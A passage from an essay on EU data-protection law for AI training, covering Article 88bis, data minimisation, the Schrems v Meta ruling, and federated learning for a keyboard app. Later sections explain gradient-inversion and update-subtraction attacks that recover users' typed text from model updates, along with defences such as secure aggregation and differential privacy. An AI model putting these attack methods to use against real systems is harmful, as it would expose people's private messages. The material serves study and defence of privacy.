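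ETUCE objected that the article could create a presumption in favour of AI. Judges might infer that legislators singled out AI training because they thought it especially valuable, and so give the developer's interest more weight. This is a real risk for data that companies already hold, such as twenty years of social media posts. The device-access rule no longer protects such posts, so the compatibility test and the balance of interests become the main obstacles to training on them. The company does the balancing first, and a regulator may review it years later or not at all.

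So noyb's claim overstates what Article 88bis permits but identifies where the article could do harm. The article would probably make the balancing step easier for developers to pass while leaving the necessity step unchanged, and design A for the keyboard fails the necessity step.

Opponents also make economic arguments. noyb expects the article to benefit mostly American companies, since few European ones hold as much data or can raise as much capital. CERRE supports codifying the legal basis, but it also found that several measures in the Omnibus could strengthen large incumbents, which can absorb compliance costs that smaller firms cannot. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi asked legislators to reject the whole package, even after the first Council draft removed some of the changes it disliked most.

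### Sensitive data left in training sets

The Omnibus would also relax the ban on processing sensitive data. The Commission proposed an exception for developing and operating AI, with duties that CERRE summarises as "avoid–remove–protect". A developer would have to try not to collect sensitive data, remove what it finds, and protect whatever it cannot remove without disproportionate effort.

The Council narrowed the exception to "incidental and residual" processing. According to the presidency's April note, this means the controller does not set out to process sensitive data but does so as a result of its main processing. Cornelißen reports that under the October version, a company that finds such data must delete them. If that is technically impossible, it must keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. One Cypriot draft also excluded data collected through prompts,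 the text that people type into AI systems, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

The narrower version still has critics. AK EUROPA (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, considered the GDPR's existing rules sufficient and saw no need to privilege AI. Latvia warned, in comments compiled by the Council of the EU, that an exception for one technology could fragment the law. But the existing rules, as the Court interpreted them in 2023, come close to banning any training on large collections of ordinary text. The Cologne court avoided that result only with a strained reading of Article 9. Writing an exception that requires deletion is more honest than relying on such a reading, and it gives the people concerned more protection.

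The exception would probably not help design A. A company that uploads everything its customers type knows that their messages will mention illnesses and religion, so it would struggle to call its collection of that data incidental. Its case would be stronger if it filtered the text on the phone and uploaded only short phrases, because any sensitive data left over would then be residual. Typed messages also resemble prompts, so an exclusion like the one in the Cypriot draft could be another obstacle if legislators extended its logic. Design B fits the exception better because the phone can skip sensitive messages before training and the company receives no text to search or delete. The company would still have to prevent the model from repeating anything it had memorised.

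### Germany's vote and the Parliament

Accounts differ on how Germany voted in October. noyb wrote that the Council had approved the text with German support, but Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Rudl's account is more specific about the vote and includes Germany's reasons. Government sources said Germany had wanted an impact assessment first and disagreed with the Council's rule on how often websites may repeat a cookie request. Cornelißen adds that Germany considered the protection of trade secrets too weak.

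The two accounts are compatible if noyb meant support for the AI article. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Germany had pushed harder than any other member state for looser rules. About a week before the ambassadors' meeting of 7 October, Germany had halted a vote and proposed exempting certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR. A vote against the package is therefore weak evidence of Germany's view of Article 88bis. Estonia, by contrast, had opposed the article itself, as had Bulgaria and Latvia, because it departs from the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data.

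The European Parliament is also divided. Of the two members responsible for the file, Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, has ruled out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants real deregulation and thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies without freer use of data. In early October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments. Parliament expected to settle its position in February 2027, and *Digitaler Omnibus*, netzpolitik.org's running coverage of the package, listed no vote on it by 17 November 2026. Negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission can begin only after that vote. Until those negotiations finish, a keyboard company must rely on Article 6(1)(f) as it stands, with the EDPB's opinion as its main guide.

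## Data minimisation and how much data a model needs

The data minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. It applies whatever the legal basis, so it limits how much text the company may take from design A keyboards even if every owner freely agrees to the uploads.

### Adequate, relevant and necessary

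Data are relevant if they relate to the purpose. Biega and Finck give the example of an online shop that asks for customers' full date of birth to recommend products, which is irrelevant unless the recommendations are based on astrology. For a next-word model, the words before the cursor are relevant, but the phone's battery level isn't. The relevance requirement stops companies from collecting data merely because they might be valuable later.

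Data are adequate if they are good enough for the purpose, which can require processing more data. Biega and Finck point to models that work badly for demographic groups with few examples in the training set. More data about those groups may be the only way to satisfy the GDPR's principles of fairness and accuracy. If a keyboard company trains its model almost entirely on messages in the standard language, the model's suggestions will be poor for speakers of a regional dialect, and the company may need more text from them. Adequacy does not justify collecting more text from everybody, because the company does not need it.

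The necessity requirement limits a company to the smallest amount of personal data that achieves its purpose. If it can get the same result with less, or with anonymous data, processing the surplus is unlawful. The 1995 Directive was looser, since it prohibited only data that were "excessive". Necessity also depends on the purpose. A billing address may be necessary for sending invoices but not for recommending products, in which case the company can use it only for the invoices.

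Whether data is "necessary" for training a model depends on how well the model has to perform. A few thousand sentences may be enough for a keyboard that usually suggests a sensible word, but far too few for one that beats every competitor. Expressing the purpose as a measurement helps, but Biega and Finck point out that the company still has to choose the measure, decide how to obtain its value, and say whether it must improve on average or for each person who supplies data. Choosing the measure is awkward because engineers often measure something convenient, such as clicks, instead of what they care about, such as user satisfaction.

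### Schrems v Meta

The leading judgment on data minimisation concerns advertising, and it sets an outer limit on how much a company can use. Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, sued Meta in Austria over its use of his data on Facebook. Meta combined what he did on the network with what he did on other companies' websites and apps. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024), a press release, describes how Meta obtained the outside data:

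- Cookies, small files on the user's device, showed Meta where visits came from.
- Social plug-ins, such as the "like" button on a news site, sent Meta the address of the page, the time and the visitor's IP address. This happened as soon as the page loaded, even if the visitor never clicked the button.
- Pixels, pieces of code that advertisers put on their own sites, recorded whether people who had seen an advertisement on Facebook later visited the site or bought something.

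The websites included those of political parties and some for gay readers, according to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch. Schrems then received advertisements for an Austrian politician and others aimed at gay people.

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 4 October 2024, on a question from the Austrian Supreme Court, that data minimisation bars a platform from combining and analysing all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without limits on time or type. The ruling, *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (EUR-Lex, 2024), covers data from the user and from third parties, whether the company collected them on the platform or elsewhere.

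The Court called storing data for advertising without a time limit "a disproportionate interference" with users' rights, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. On the type of data, it held that a controller may not collect data indiscriminately and must limit collection to what its purpose strictly requires. It also relied on Article 25(2) of the GDPR, which requires a company's default settings to limit processing to the data necessary for each specific purpose. Hunton's *CJEU rules that principle of minimization limits the personal data* adds that the Court regarded tracking people both on and off the platform as particularly intrusive.

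The other remaining question concerned Schrems's sexual orientation, which he had mentioned at a public panel discussion in Vienna in 2019. The Court held that even if he had made this public, Meta could not process other data about his orientation gathered elsewhere. Meta responded that it does not use sensitive categories of data to personalise advertisements, according to the BBC's *Meta must limit data for personalised ads*.

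The judgment does not specify how many months are too long or which types of data a platform must leave out, so national courts have to decide that case by case. The ruling is still unusually strict, according to datenrecht.ch, because the Court prohibited the practice outright when it could have left the whole balancing exercise to the Austrian judges.

A keyboard company could object that the ruling mentions only targeted advertising. Advertisers want to learn about a particular person, whereas a company training a shared model wants to learn about language. That difference could justify keeping data longer or collecting a wider range of text. This argument does not help design A much as it stands, because the company uploads everything its customers type, including passwords, without distinguishing between types of data. If the company took only ordinary sentences and deleted them after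 a month, it would respect the limits on both time and type of data, but the judgment would give it no guidance on whether to collect from ten thousand people or ten million.

### How many examples are necessary?

Engineers describe the relation between the amount of data and a model's performance with a learning curve. Suppose that the error rate of a keyboard model trained on *n* examples is

error = 0.10 + 0.9 / √*n*.

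The curve is invented but its shape is realistic, although real next-word models are wrong far more often. The 0.10 is error that no amount of data removes, for instance because people do not always type the most predictable word. The second term shrinks as *n* grows, but more and more slowly. For simplicity, each example comes from a different person.

| Examples | 0.9 / √*n* | Error rate | Wrong suggestions per 1,000 |
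|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 12.8% | 128 |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 10.9% | 109 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 10.3% | 103 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 10.1% | 101 |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 examples means reading the text of 90,000 more people, and it prevents about six wrong suggestions in every thousand. Whether the company needs the extra examples depends on its target. For an error rate of 11% it needs only 8,100 examples, so 10,000 is more than enough. For 10.5% it needs 32,400, and for 10.3% it needs 90,000. If the company says it wants the lowest possible error rate, no number is enough, because every extra example lowers the error slightly.

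The company first chooses the model's performance target, since a controller sets its own purposes. Under the accountability principle, it must be able to defend that choice to a regulator, and a court can overrule both the company and the regulator. Neither the law nor the test from the 2023 Meta judgment sets a numerical target. The test is whether a less intrusive method would work "just as effectively". Read literally, it favours the company, because a model with a 10.9% error rate is measurably less effective than one with 10.3%.

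The Schrems reasoning suggests a better test because it treats data minimisation as a matter of proportionality. A court could accept that the extra examples help and still ask whether six fewer wrong suggestions in a thousand justify reading the private messages of 90,000 more people. That improvement probably doesn't justify the extra data for a keyboard, since most owners would not notice the difference, but six fewer errors in a thousand could easily justify it for a model that detects cancer in scans.

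A company that sets its performance target after seeing the learning curve can always choose a target that requires the data it already has. To avoid this, it could estimate the curve from a small sample and record its target before collecting the rest.

### A rule for when to stop

*Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues, 2021) proposes a rule for deciding when to stop collecting data as they come in. Collection stops once the slope of the learning curve, meaning how much the error falls with each additional example, drops below a threshold.

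On the invented curve, each extra example lowers the error rate by 0.45 / *n*^1.5. If the company stops when that reduction falls below one ten-millionth, it uses about 27,000 examples. If it sets the threshold one-tenth as large, it uses about 127,000.

A real company does not know its curve and has to estimate it. The method, named FIDO, repeats three steps:

1. Collect a small batch of data.
2. Train the model on samples of different sizes from everything collected so far, measure the error each time, and fit a curve to the results.
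3. Calculate the slope at the current size, and stop if it is below the threshold.

Most earlier researchers had fitted a single power law, a formula of the type *a* / *n*^*b*. Shanmugam and colleagues joined three power laws end to end, because Joel Hestness and colleagues had found that learning curves in machine translation pass through three phases. The error stays high while there is very little data, then falls steadily as data accumulate, and finally flattens out. A formula fitted mainly to the middle phase predicts that the steady fall will continue, so it overstates the benefit of more data.

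The team tested this on recommendation systems that predict how users will rate films and local businesses they have not yet rated. One test used 1,500 people's ratings of businesses and collected 2% of the available ratings at a time. Someone who knew the full curve would have stopped collecting at 42% of the data. FIDO stopped at 41%. Three versions of the single power law stopped between 53% and 73%, so a company that relied on them would have taken considerably more than it needed. A fourth alternative, with an added exponential term, stopped too early, at 25%.

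Comparing the last two measurements did nearly as well as FIDO in that test, stopping at 39%. But it failed when the team replaced random collection with query by committee, which asks for the ratings on which several prediction methods disagree most. The comparison then stopped at 23% whatever the threshold, while FIDO followed the ideal stopping point much more closely, though it was noisier on the smaller datasets.

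In the same experiment, the ideal stopping point depended heavily on the threshold. When the researchers lowered the threshold from five ten-millionths per rating to two and then to one, the ideal stopping point moved from 21% of the data to 36% and then to 96%. A company can use FIDO to detect when it has reached its threshold, but somebody still has to choose that threshold. Shanmugam and colleagues suggest asking users what they prefer, or setting the threshold so low that users would not notice the difference. Either would be a more defensible basis than the company's own wishes.

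### Whose accuracy counts

An average error rate can hide large differences between people. Suppose that 1% of the keyboard's examples come from speakers of a regional dialect, and that the invented curve applies to them separately. With 10,000 examples, the company has 100 from dialect speakers, and their error rate is 19%, against about 11% for everyone else. Collecting 90,000 more examples at random adds 900 from dialect speakers and reduces their error rate to 12.8%. Asking dialect speakers for 900 more examples has the same effect without collecting 89,100 examples from other people. But the company would first have to find out who speaks the dialect, and that information may itself be sensitive if it suggests a person's ethnic origin.

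*Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of minimising data. Under global minimisation, a company keeps the smallest record per user for which average quality falls by no more than a set amount. Per-user minimisation applies that limit to the fall in quality for each individual.

They tested both on about 2,500 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. The system kept the full records of 70% of the users. For the remaining 30%, it had only a few ratings from each user and predicted others that the researchers had held back. They tried two standard algorithms. The nearest-neighbour method predicts a rating from those of the 30 most similar users, while matrix factorisation describes each user and each film with 30 learned numbers and combines them. The table gives the typical prediction error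 in stars when the researchers chose the visible ratings at random. Ratings run from 0.5 to 5 stars.

| Ratings visible per user | Share of data withheld | Error, nearest neighbours | Error, matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 0.915 | 0.818 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.828 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.013 | 0.843 |
| 3 | 96% | 1.051 | 0.861 |
| 1 | 99% | 1.062 | 0.876 |

Withholding 90% of a user's ratings raised the error of matrix factorisation by only 0.025 stars. This is partly because people rate films similarly. In the system's data, 61% of ratings were 3, 3.5 or 4, so even a crude guess is rarely far off. The system also still had complete records for most users. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a company with a lot of data about other people can serve new users with little data about them, but weaker evidence that a company can build the shared model from little data,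 which is the keyboard company's problem.

The loss for the nearest-neighbour method was about four times as large, at 0.098 stars. This difference makes the legal test harder to apply, because the amount of data a company needs depends on its algorithm. A company with an inefficient method could argue that it needs more data than its competitors. The reference to less intrusive means in the case law should rule out that argument where a method that needs less data is easily available, but small companies may have fewer methods to choose from.

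The choice of ratings also mattered. With the nearest-neighbour method, seven ratings of widely watched films gave almost the same error as fifteen random ones. With matrix factorisation, when the system saw only ratings of a user's favourite films, the error rose from 0.886 with one film to 0.999 with fifteen.

Average quality held up well, but some individuals lost a lot. Losses varied most among people with few ratings and people with unusual tastes. The users who had the lowest errors with full data also tended to lose the most. Biega and colleagues describe these users as underserved by the system, which contradicts their own results. Six characteristics, including the number of ratings and the variety of films, explained at most about a tenth of the differences in loss for the nearest-neighbour method and two fifths for matrix factorisation, so a company could not easily predict whom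 to ask for more data.

The GDPR does not specify which version of minimisation it requires. Adequacy and fairness suggest that the company should consider quality for each person, but guaranteeing quality for everyone means collecting more data from everyone or asking different people for different amounts. Shanmugam and colleagues found that methods which choose the most informative data took a large share of it from a small group of users. Those users also tended to get better recommendations, and some would probably agree to give more data in return, but only if the company asked them.

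### Smaller datasets and privacy

People might expect a company that has minimised its data to have made them safe as well. Ganesh and colleagues tested this by treating minimisation as an optimisation problem. They represented a dataset as a table with one row per person and one column per item of information, and let an algorithm delete any individual cell. The algorithm looks for the table with the fewest remaining cells that still satisfies

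error after deletion − error before deletion ≤ α,

where α is the largest loss of quality that the company will accept. The algorithm can keep one person's income and delete another's, as the law's concern with individuals seems to require. An exact solution takes too long to compute, so the team compared several approximate methods.

On a dataset of 11,162 customers from a bank's telephone marketing campaign, the best method kept 18.75% of the cells with a 2% loss of accuracy, and 6.25% with a 5% loss. The team also ran the method five times with different random starting conditions, deleting three quarters of the cells each time. No two of the resulting tables had more than 25.51% of their cells in common, so there may be no particular set of data that a model needs. A company can rarely show that it needs one person's age or income, only that it needs roughly a certain amount of that kind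 of data.

The researchers then attacked the smaller datasets in two ways. In the re-identification test, the attacker has a complete copy of each original record and tries to find the matching record in the minimised table. A score of 1 means the right record is always the best match. On a second dataset, images of handwritten digits, most methods still scored close to 1 when only about a fifth of the data remained. In the reconstruction test, the attacker fills in the deleted cells using statistics from similar public data. The risk remained significant on both datasets even at the smallest sizes, because items of information about a person tend to be correlated.

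The re-identification test assumes a powerful attacker, who already knows everything in the record and would learn only that the person is in the dataset. It shows that records remain recognisable but doesn't measure how much a thief would gain from them. The MovieLens experiment, however, gives some evidence of the risk from an attacker who knows less. When the system saw three random ratings per user, knowing about two of the films a user had rated was enough, on average, to pick out that user's profile.

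Deleting whole records at random reduced re-identification risk roughly in line with the size of the dataset, because people whose records are gone can't be re-identified. Deleting the same columns for everyone worked poorly, because a few of the remaining columns could still single people out. Ganesh and colleagues had more success when they changed the algorithm's objective to favour deleting the columns with the most distinct values, such as telephone numbers. On the digits data, this cut re-identification risk by more than half for the same loss of accuracy.

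A keyboard company could therefore discard 80% of its uploaded text, lose little accuracy and still hold sentences that identify their authors. It would have to protect the remaining text under the GDPR's separate principle of integrity and confidentiality. Shanmugam and colleagues note that it is unsettled whether data minimisation itself requires a company to pseudonymise its data, or to prefer ordinary data to sensitive data.

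### Kinds of minimisation

Engineers already use many techniques that reduce data, usually to save money or improve a model. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey whose title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", sorts thirteen families of these techniques by what they reduce, who applies them and which attackers they stop. The table gives examples for the keyboard.

| What the company reduces | Keyboard example | What remains exposed |
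|---|---|---|
| Number of records | Train on text from 10,000 phones, not a million | Everything the remaining owners wrote |
| Detail in each record | Remove account names; replace exact times with the week | Anything an attacker can infer from the rest |
| Readability of the data | Replace sentences with numerical codes that keep only what the model needs | Whatever an attacker can recover from the codes |
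| Number of requests | Ask only for examples about which the model is uncertain | The text of the people it asks, which the model may rely on more heavily |

Article 5(1)(c) limits collection as well as later use, so it matters legally whether the company reduces the data before or after they leave the phone. The optimisation in Ganesh and colleagues' study starts from a full dataset, so a company that used it would already have collected everything. FIDO limits collection, though it needs some initial data to begin fitting its performance curve. Federated learning also acts before any text leaves the phone.

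Reducing one risk can increase another. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change a trained model, generally requires more training data for the same accuracy. A company that adopts it may protect people better against those who study the finished model, but collect more data to do so. If a company trains on a smaller selection of text but keeps the amount of computation the same, the model processes each example more often and becomes more likely to memorise it.

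Staab and colleagues found no agreed way to measure any of these effects, and no standard dataset for comparing methods. They recommend benchmarks that match legal concepts such as necessity, so that regulators can see what is technically feasible. If a regulator now asks a keyboard company for proof of minimisation, the company will probably choose its own way to measure it.

### The objection from scale

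The evidence so far comes from small models and narrow tasks. Developers of large language models have become used to better results from more text, and some critics conclude that data minimisation cannot work for them. Biega and Finck quote several versions of this view. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Yann Padova wrote that big data needs collection on an unprecedented scale, and Mark MacCarthy thought that following the principle "would sacrifice considerable social benefit". The argument takes the form of a dilemma:

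1. A large model keeps improving as its developer adds data, so there is no point at which more data stop helping.
2. If "necessary" means necessary for an acceptable model, a much smaller one would usually do, and the rule forbids large models.
3. If "necessary" means necessary for the best possible model, every example counts, and the rule forbids nothing.

One reply to the claim that companies need unlimited data is that returns diminish. Biega and Finck cite studies of search, translation, speech and image recognition in which each addition of data helped less than the one before. The invented curve also has diminishing returns, but its error rate never stops falling. Diminishing returns therefore refute the claim only if somebody has set the smallest improvement worth having. They are also weak evidence about a general-purpose model, which has thousands of uses. A model that has learned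 all it can about common phrases may still be improving at medical questions or rare languages.

A stronger reply is that the rule limits only personal data. A developer can add as many encyclopaedias, textbooks and computer programs as it likes, provided it leaves out as much information about people as it can. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping take this approach. The dilemma is therefore less severe than it looks, but it remains because ordinary text is full of information about people and, as the Cologne court accepted, is hard to anonymise reliably. A keyboard company has even less room to leave out personal data, because it wants to train on its customers' messages.

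The data minimisation rule also forbids much processing even if every sentence is useful. For example, a next-word model loses almost no accuracy when passwords and device identifiers are excluded. Under the Schrems judgment, a controller must distinguish between types of data in this way and limit how long it keeps the data. Both duties apply regardless of how much data the model needs before its accuracy levels off.

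The second and third steps assume that necessity means either the minimum for some result or the maximum that helps. Proportionality allows an amount in between, where the last gain in accuracy must be worth the intrusion. This works for the keyboard, because the company can state the gain in wrong suggestions per thousand and a judge can understand it. For a general assistant, the gain is spread across uses that nobody has listed, and the developer will describe it as large. Regulators could require measurable targets for each stage of training, but the developer would probably draft them, and the requirement would be only as strict as the targets. Without such a requirement, data minimisation limits the kinds of personal data that go into a large model much more effectively than the amount. A developer could remove names, contact details and health information from web pages as well as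 filters allow, then train on all the remaining text it is otherwise entitled to use.

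## Does sending only model updates satisfy data minimisation?

In design B the keyboard company never receives typed text, so federated learning looks like an obvious way to minimise data. McMahan and colleagues called it "a direct application" of focused collection, which they treated as the same principle as data minimisation. Their argument has four premises:

1. The principle limits what a company collects and keeps.
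2. In federated learning the company collects only model updates.
3. An update never contains more information than the text behind it, and generally contains much less.
4. The company has no reason to store an update once it has applied it.

The principle of focused collection limits the data a company collects and keeps. Data minimisation under the GDPR is broader because it covers all processing, including training on the phone. In Europe, the argument that only model updates are sent can therefore show at most that the company's server receives no more data than it needs.

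The connection can also identify the phone, so the server may receive more than the update. Suliman and Leith report in *Two Models are Better than One* (2022) that most of the usage data Google collects from Android phones carries an identifier that Google can link to the owner's account. Averaging needs only the update and the number of examples used to compute it. McMahan and colleagues therefore suggested that phones could send their updates through an anonymising network such as Tor, or through a trusted third party.

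In plain federated averaging, anyone who has the shared model from before and after a round can subtract one from the other to recover the average of that round's updates. A company that deletes every update but archives every version of the model therefore still has all the averages.

### What an update reveals

The claim that an update never contains more information than the text follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that no calculation on data can add information about what the data describe. The theorem proves little about privacy, since a complete copy of the text would also satisfy it.

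The theorem does not establish that updates generally contain much less information than the training data. A phone that trains on 256 four-word sentences uses about 1,000 words, or some five kilobytes of text. One model for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, has a 10,000-word vocabulary and 2.4 million parameters, so an uncompressed update takes up about ten megabytes, enough to hold the whole text well over a thousand times.

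McMahan and colleagues gave their own counterexample in a footnote. If a model has one parameter per word, and training changes only the parameters of words that occur in the text, the changed parameters show every word the person typed. A list that includes "biopsy" and "oncologist" can reveal a health concern even without the word order. The team expected the sum of many updates to a denser model to be harder to attack, though not immune.

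Suliman and Leith found a similar weakness in the next-word model they extracted from the Gboard app. Its last layer has a number, called a bias, for each of 9,502 words, which makes that word more or less likely regardless of what came before it. When a phone trains on a sentence, the biases of the words in it move in one direction and those of all other words tend to move in the other. Comparing the biases before and after training therefore shows which words were typed. For the test sentence "learning online is not so private", exactly six biases stood out, one for each word.

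A model that has just trained on someone's sentences tends to reproduce them, so the researchers used the updated model to find the order of the words. They had it complete sentences using only words on the list, and kept the sentences that the training had made much more probable.

Word recovery worked well on sets of 16 to 256 sentences from a collection of real text messages, however long the phone trained and however it divided the text into batches. Names and slang outside the vocabulary came out only as unknown words. The recovered word order was most accurate after 50 or more passes through the text, whereas McMahan and colleagues' large next-word experiment used one. One pass still sometimes gave good sentences. The researchers generated the updates themselves rather than intercepting them from real phones. The attack needs one phone's update, which the company's server can access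 unless something hides it.

### Reconstruction experiments since 2019

That attack exploits a peculiarity of next-word models, whose correct outputs are the typed words themselves. A more general method came from Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. A gradient is the list of numbers that shows how the model's error would change with each parameter, and in the simplest kind of federated learning it is all that a phone sends. The attacker starts with random data *x*, calculates the gradient *g*(*x*) that they would produce, and adjusts *x* to make

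‖*g*(*x*) − *g*‖²

as small as possible, where *g* is the real gradient. When the two gradients match, *x* is usually close to the private data.

The attack recovered photographs from gradients almost pixel for pixel, and most of the wording of three sentences from a conference website. But the models were untrained, the researchers had altered the image models to suit the attack, and larger batches took longer to reconstruct. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, one reviewer doubted that the attack was plausible on gradients from many examples at once.

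For images, later research partly supported the reviewer. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) explains that this kind of attack works less well on a trained model, because different examples then produce similar gradients. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues tested modern image models in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) and found reconstruction improbable even when a participant trained on a single image. Their attacker ran the server, followed the training protocol and tried to reconstruct images by matching gradients. They did not test text or attacks that calculate the data directly.

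*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, September 2026) used direct calculation to recover 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128, from one round and without tampering with the model. Each participant took a single training step, so the result may not carry over to federated averaging, where phones take many. Even so, it means that the reassuring findings of 2025 cover only one family of gradient inversion attacks.

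Attacks on text have also improved. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) recovered text from one participant's gradients of Gemma 3, Google's four-billion-parameter language model. Even after they added light random noise to the gradients, their score for words shared with the original stayed above 70%. *SOMP* (2026) describes a method for recovering text from the combined gradients of several samples, with its largest gains on long passages and larger batches.

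Those attackers all see gradients on their way to the server. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, needed only an ordinary participant, who receives the shared model before and after a round. Their attack, published in November 2026, works as follows:

1. Subtract one version of the model from the other to get the average update, and remove the attacker's own contribution.
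2. Work out which words occur in the other participants' text.
3. Build candidate sentences from those words, preferring ones that fit the update and read fluently.
4. Calculate the gradient that each candidate would have produced, and accept the candidate only if that gradient is present in the average at a consistent strength.
5. Subtract the gradients of the accepted sentences and repeat the search on what remains.

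In the main test, four participants each trained a small language model on 32 short sentences. The attack recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly on its first pass and 100 after seven more, with no false sentences. When the averaged update covered 512 sentences, the attack recovered about two fifths, and recovery fell towards zero as the amount of text grew further.

That decline helps protect people who use a keyboard with many users. The attack gets harder as the number of words in the average grows relative to the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each word inside it. The attack recovered up to 80% of sentences when there were four times as many words as the width. Gboard's model has 670 units in its main layer, so if 6,500 phones each trained on only ten words, the ratio would be almost a hundred to one. Gboard's model is a different type, so the comparison is rough,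 and attacks have become stronger every year. But a keyboard that averages updates from thousands of phones is much safer than a group of four hospitals.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides each phone's update from the company, which learns only the sum. In 2017, Google researchers published a protocol that masks each update with random numbers, which cancel out when the updates are added.

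Suppose three phones hold the values 5, 2 and 4, each standing for one parameter of an update. Every pair of phones agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the server does not know. The first and second phones share the mask 7, the first and third share 3, and the second and third share 6. In each pair, the lower-numbered phone adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it.

| Phone | True value | Calculation | Number sent |
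|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 + 7 + 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 − 7 + 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 − 3 − 6 | −5 |

The server adds 15 + 1 − 5 and gets 11, the same as 5 + 2 + 4, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. The server cannot work out the 5 from the 15 alone, since a different pair of masks could have produced 15 from another value. The real protocol uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so that a masked number looks completely random.

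Phones often lose their connection partway through a round. If phone 3 drops out, the server's total is 15 + 1 = 16, which still contains the masks 3 and 6. The other two phones can reveal those masks, and the server subtracts them to get 7, the sum of 5 and 2. But if phone 3's message of −5 then arrived late, the server could add 9 to it and recover phone 3's value, 4. The protocol prevents this by having each phone add another mask of its own, which the server can remove only for phones that finished the round.

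Secure aggregation has two main limits. The first is that a phone must be sure it shares masks with real phones. If the company secretly controlled phones 2 and 3, it could subtract their values from the sum and learn the 5. Suliman and Leith pointed out that Google also runs the system that verifies the phones' identity, so owners still have to trust the company. The second limit is that the sum itself can leak information. Shrikanth and colleagues' attack starts from the average, so secure aggregation does not stop it.

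### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change a result, so it also protects against attacks that try to infer personal data from the sum of the model updates. Federated learning can achieve it by clipping the updates and adding noise.

With clipping, each phone shrinks its update if the update's length exceeds a limit *C*. The length is the square root of the sum of the squares of the update's numbers. If *C* is 5, an update of (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (3, 4). Clipping alone does not prevent reconstruction. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 100 of the 128 sentences after applying it.

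The server then adds random noise to the sum, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of *z* × *C*. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained with *C* = 5, *z* = 7 and 6,500 phones per round. The standard deviation was 35, seven times the length of the largest update one phone could send. Dividing the sum by 6,500 to get the average reduces the standard deviation of the noise to about 0.005 per parameter, little enough for the model to learn.

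Staab and colleagues give the standard definition. Applied to a person's whole contribution, a procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *X* and *X*′ that differ only in that person's data, and any set of possible outputs *O*,

Pr[*A*(*X*) ∈ *O*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*A*(*X*′) ∈ *O*] + δ.

The parameter ε limits how much more likely any result can become because a person took part, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. For example, if ε is 1 and a result has a 1% probability without a certain phone, its probability with the phone is at most about 2.7%, ignoring δ.

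Google reports a related parameter, ρ, which is easier to add up over many rounds. For bell-curve noise, ρ = *d*²/2, where *d* is the largest shift that one person can cause, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The table converts three values of ρ into an attacker's best possible success rate at guessing whether a particular phone took part in the training. The attacker is assumed to know everyone else's data, and guessing at random would succeed half the time.

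| ρ | Largest shift *d* | Best possible guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 62% |
| 0.81 | 1.27 | 74% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 84% |

A ρ of 0.81 corresponds to an ε of about 9 if δ is one in ten billion. That ε makes the protection look weaker than it is, because a factor of *e*⁹, or about 8,000, can arise only for very improbable outputs. The guessing rate better describes the guarantee, which is a real limit but not a strict one.

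The guarantee covers the phone's owner, not the people the owner writes about. If three friends all type that Anna's biopsy is on Friday, the possible shift triples. With ρ = 0.81 for each phone, the highest rate at which an attacker could guess that fact correctly rises from 74% to 97%. An attacker would rarely know enough to get near that limit, but the published parameters guarantee less protection for Anna than for her friends.

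Experiments seem to conflict on whether adding noise protects model updates, largely because they add it in different places. Suliman and Leith found noise nearly useless unless there was so much that the model suffered, whereas every amount Shrikanth and colleagues tried completely stopped their attack. Suliman and Leith added noise to a single phone's update, where the noise alone has to hide the update. Noise added to a sum of updates only has to hide one contribution among many. In the 2019 experiments by Zhu and colleagues, noise strong enough to stop their attack also cut an image model's accuracy from 76.3% to 45.3%. Kalikman and colleagues show that a little noise, added without regard to what an attacker can do, may protect very little.

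### What Google and Apple do

According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023), Google introduced formal differential privacy to Gboard in February 2022, in a next-word model with ρ = 0.81. By the following year, Google had trained more than twenty Gboard language models with ρ between 0.2 and 2. Every neural next-word model in the keyboard had a differential privacy guarantee, and Google required one for future launches.

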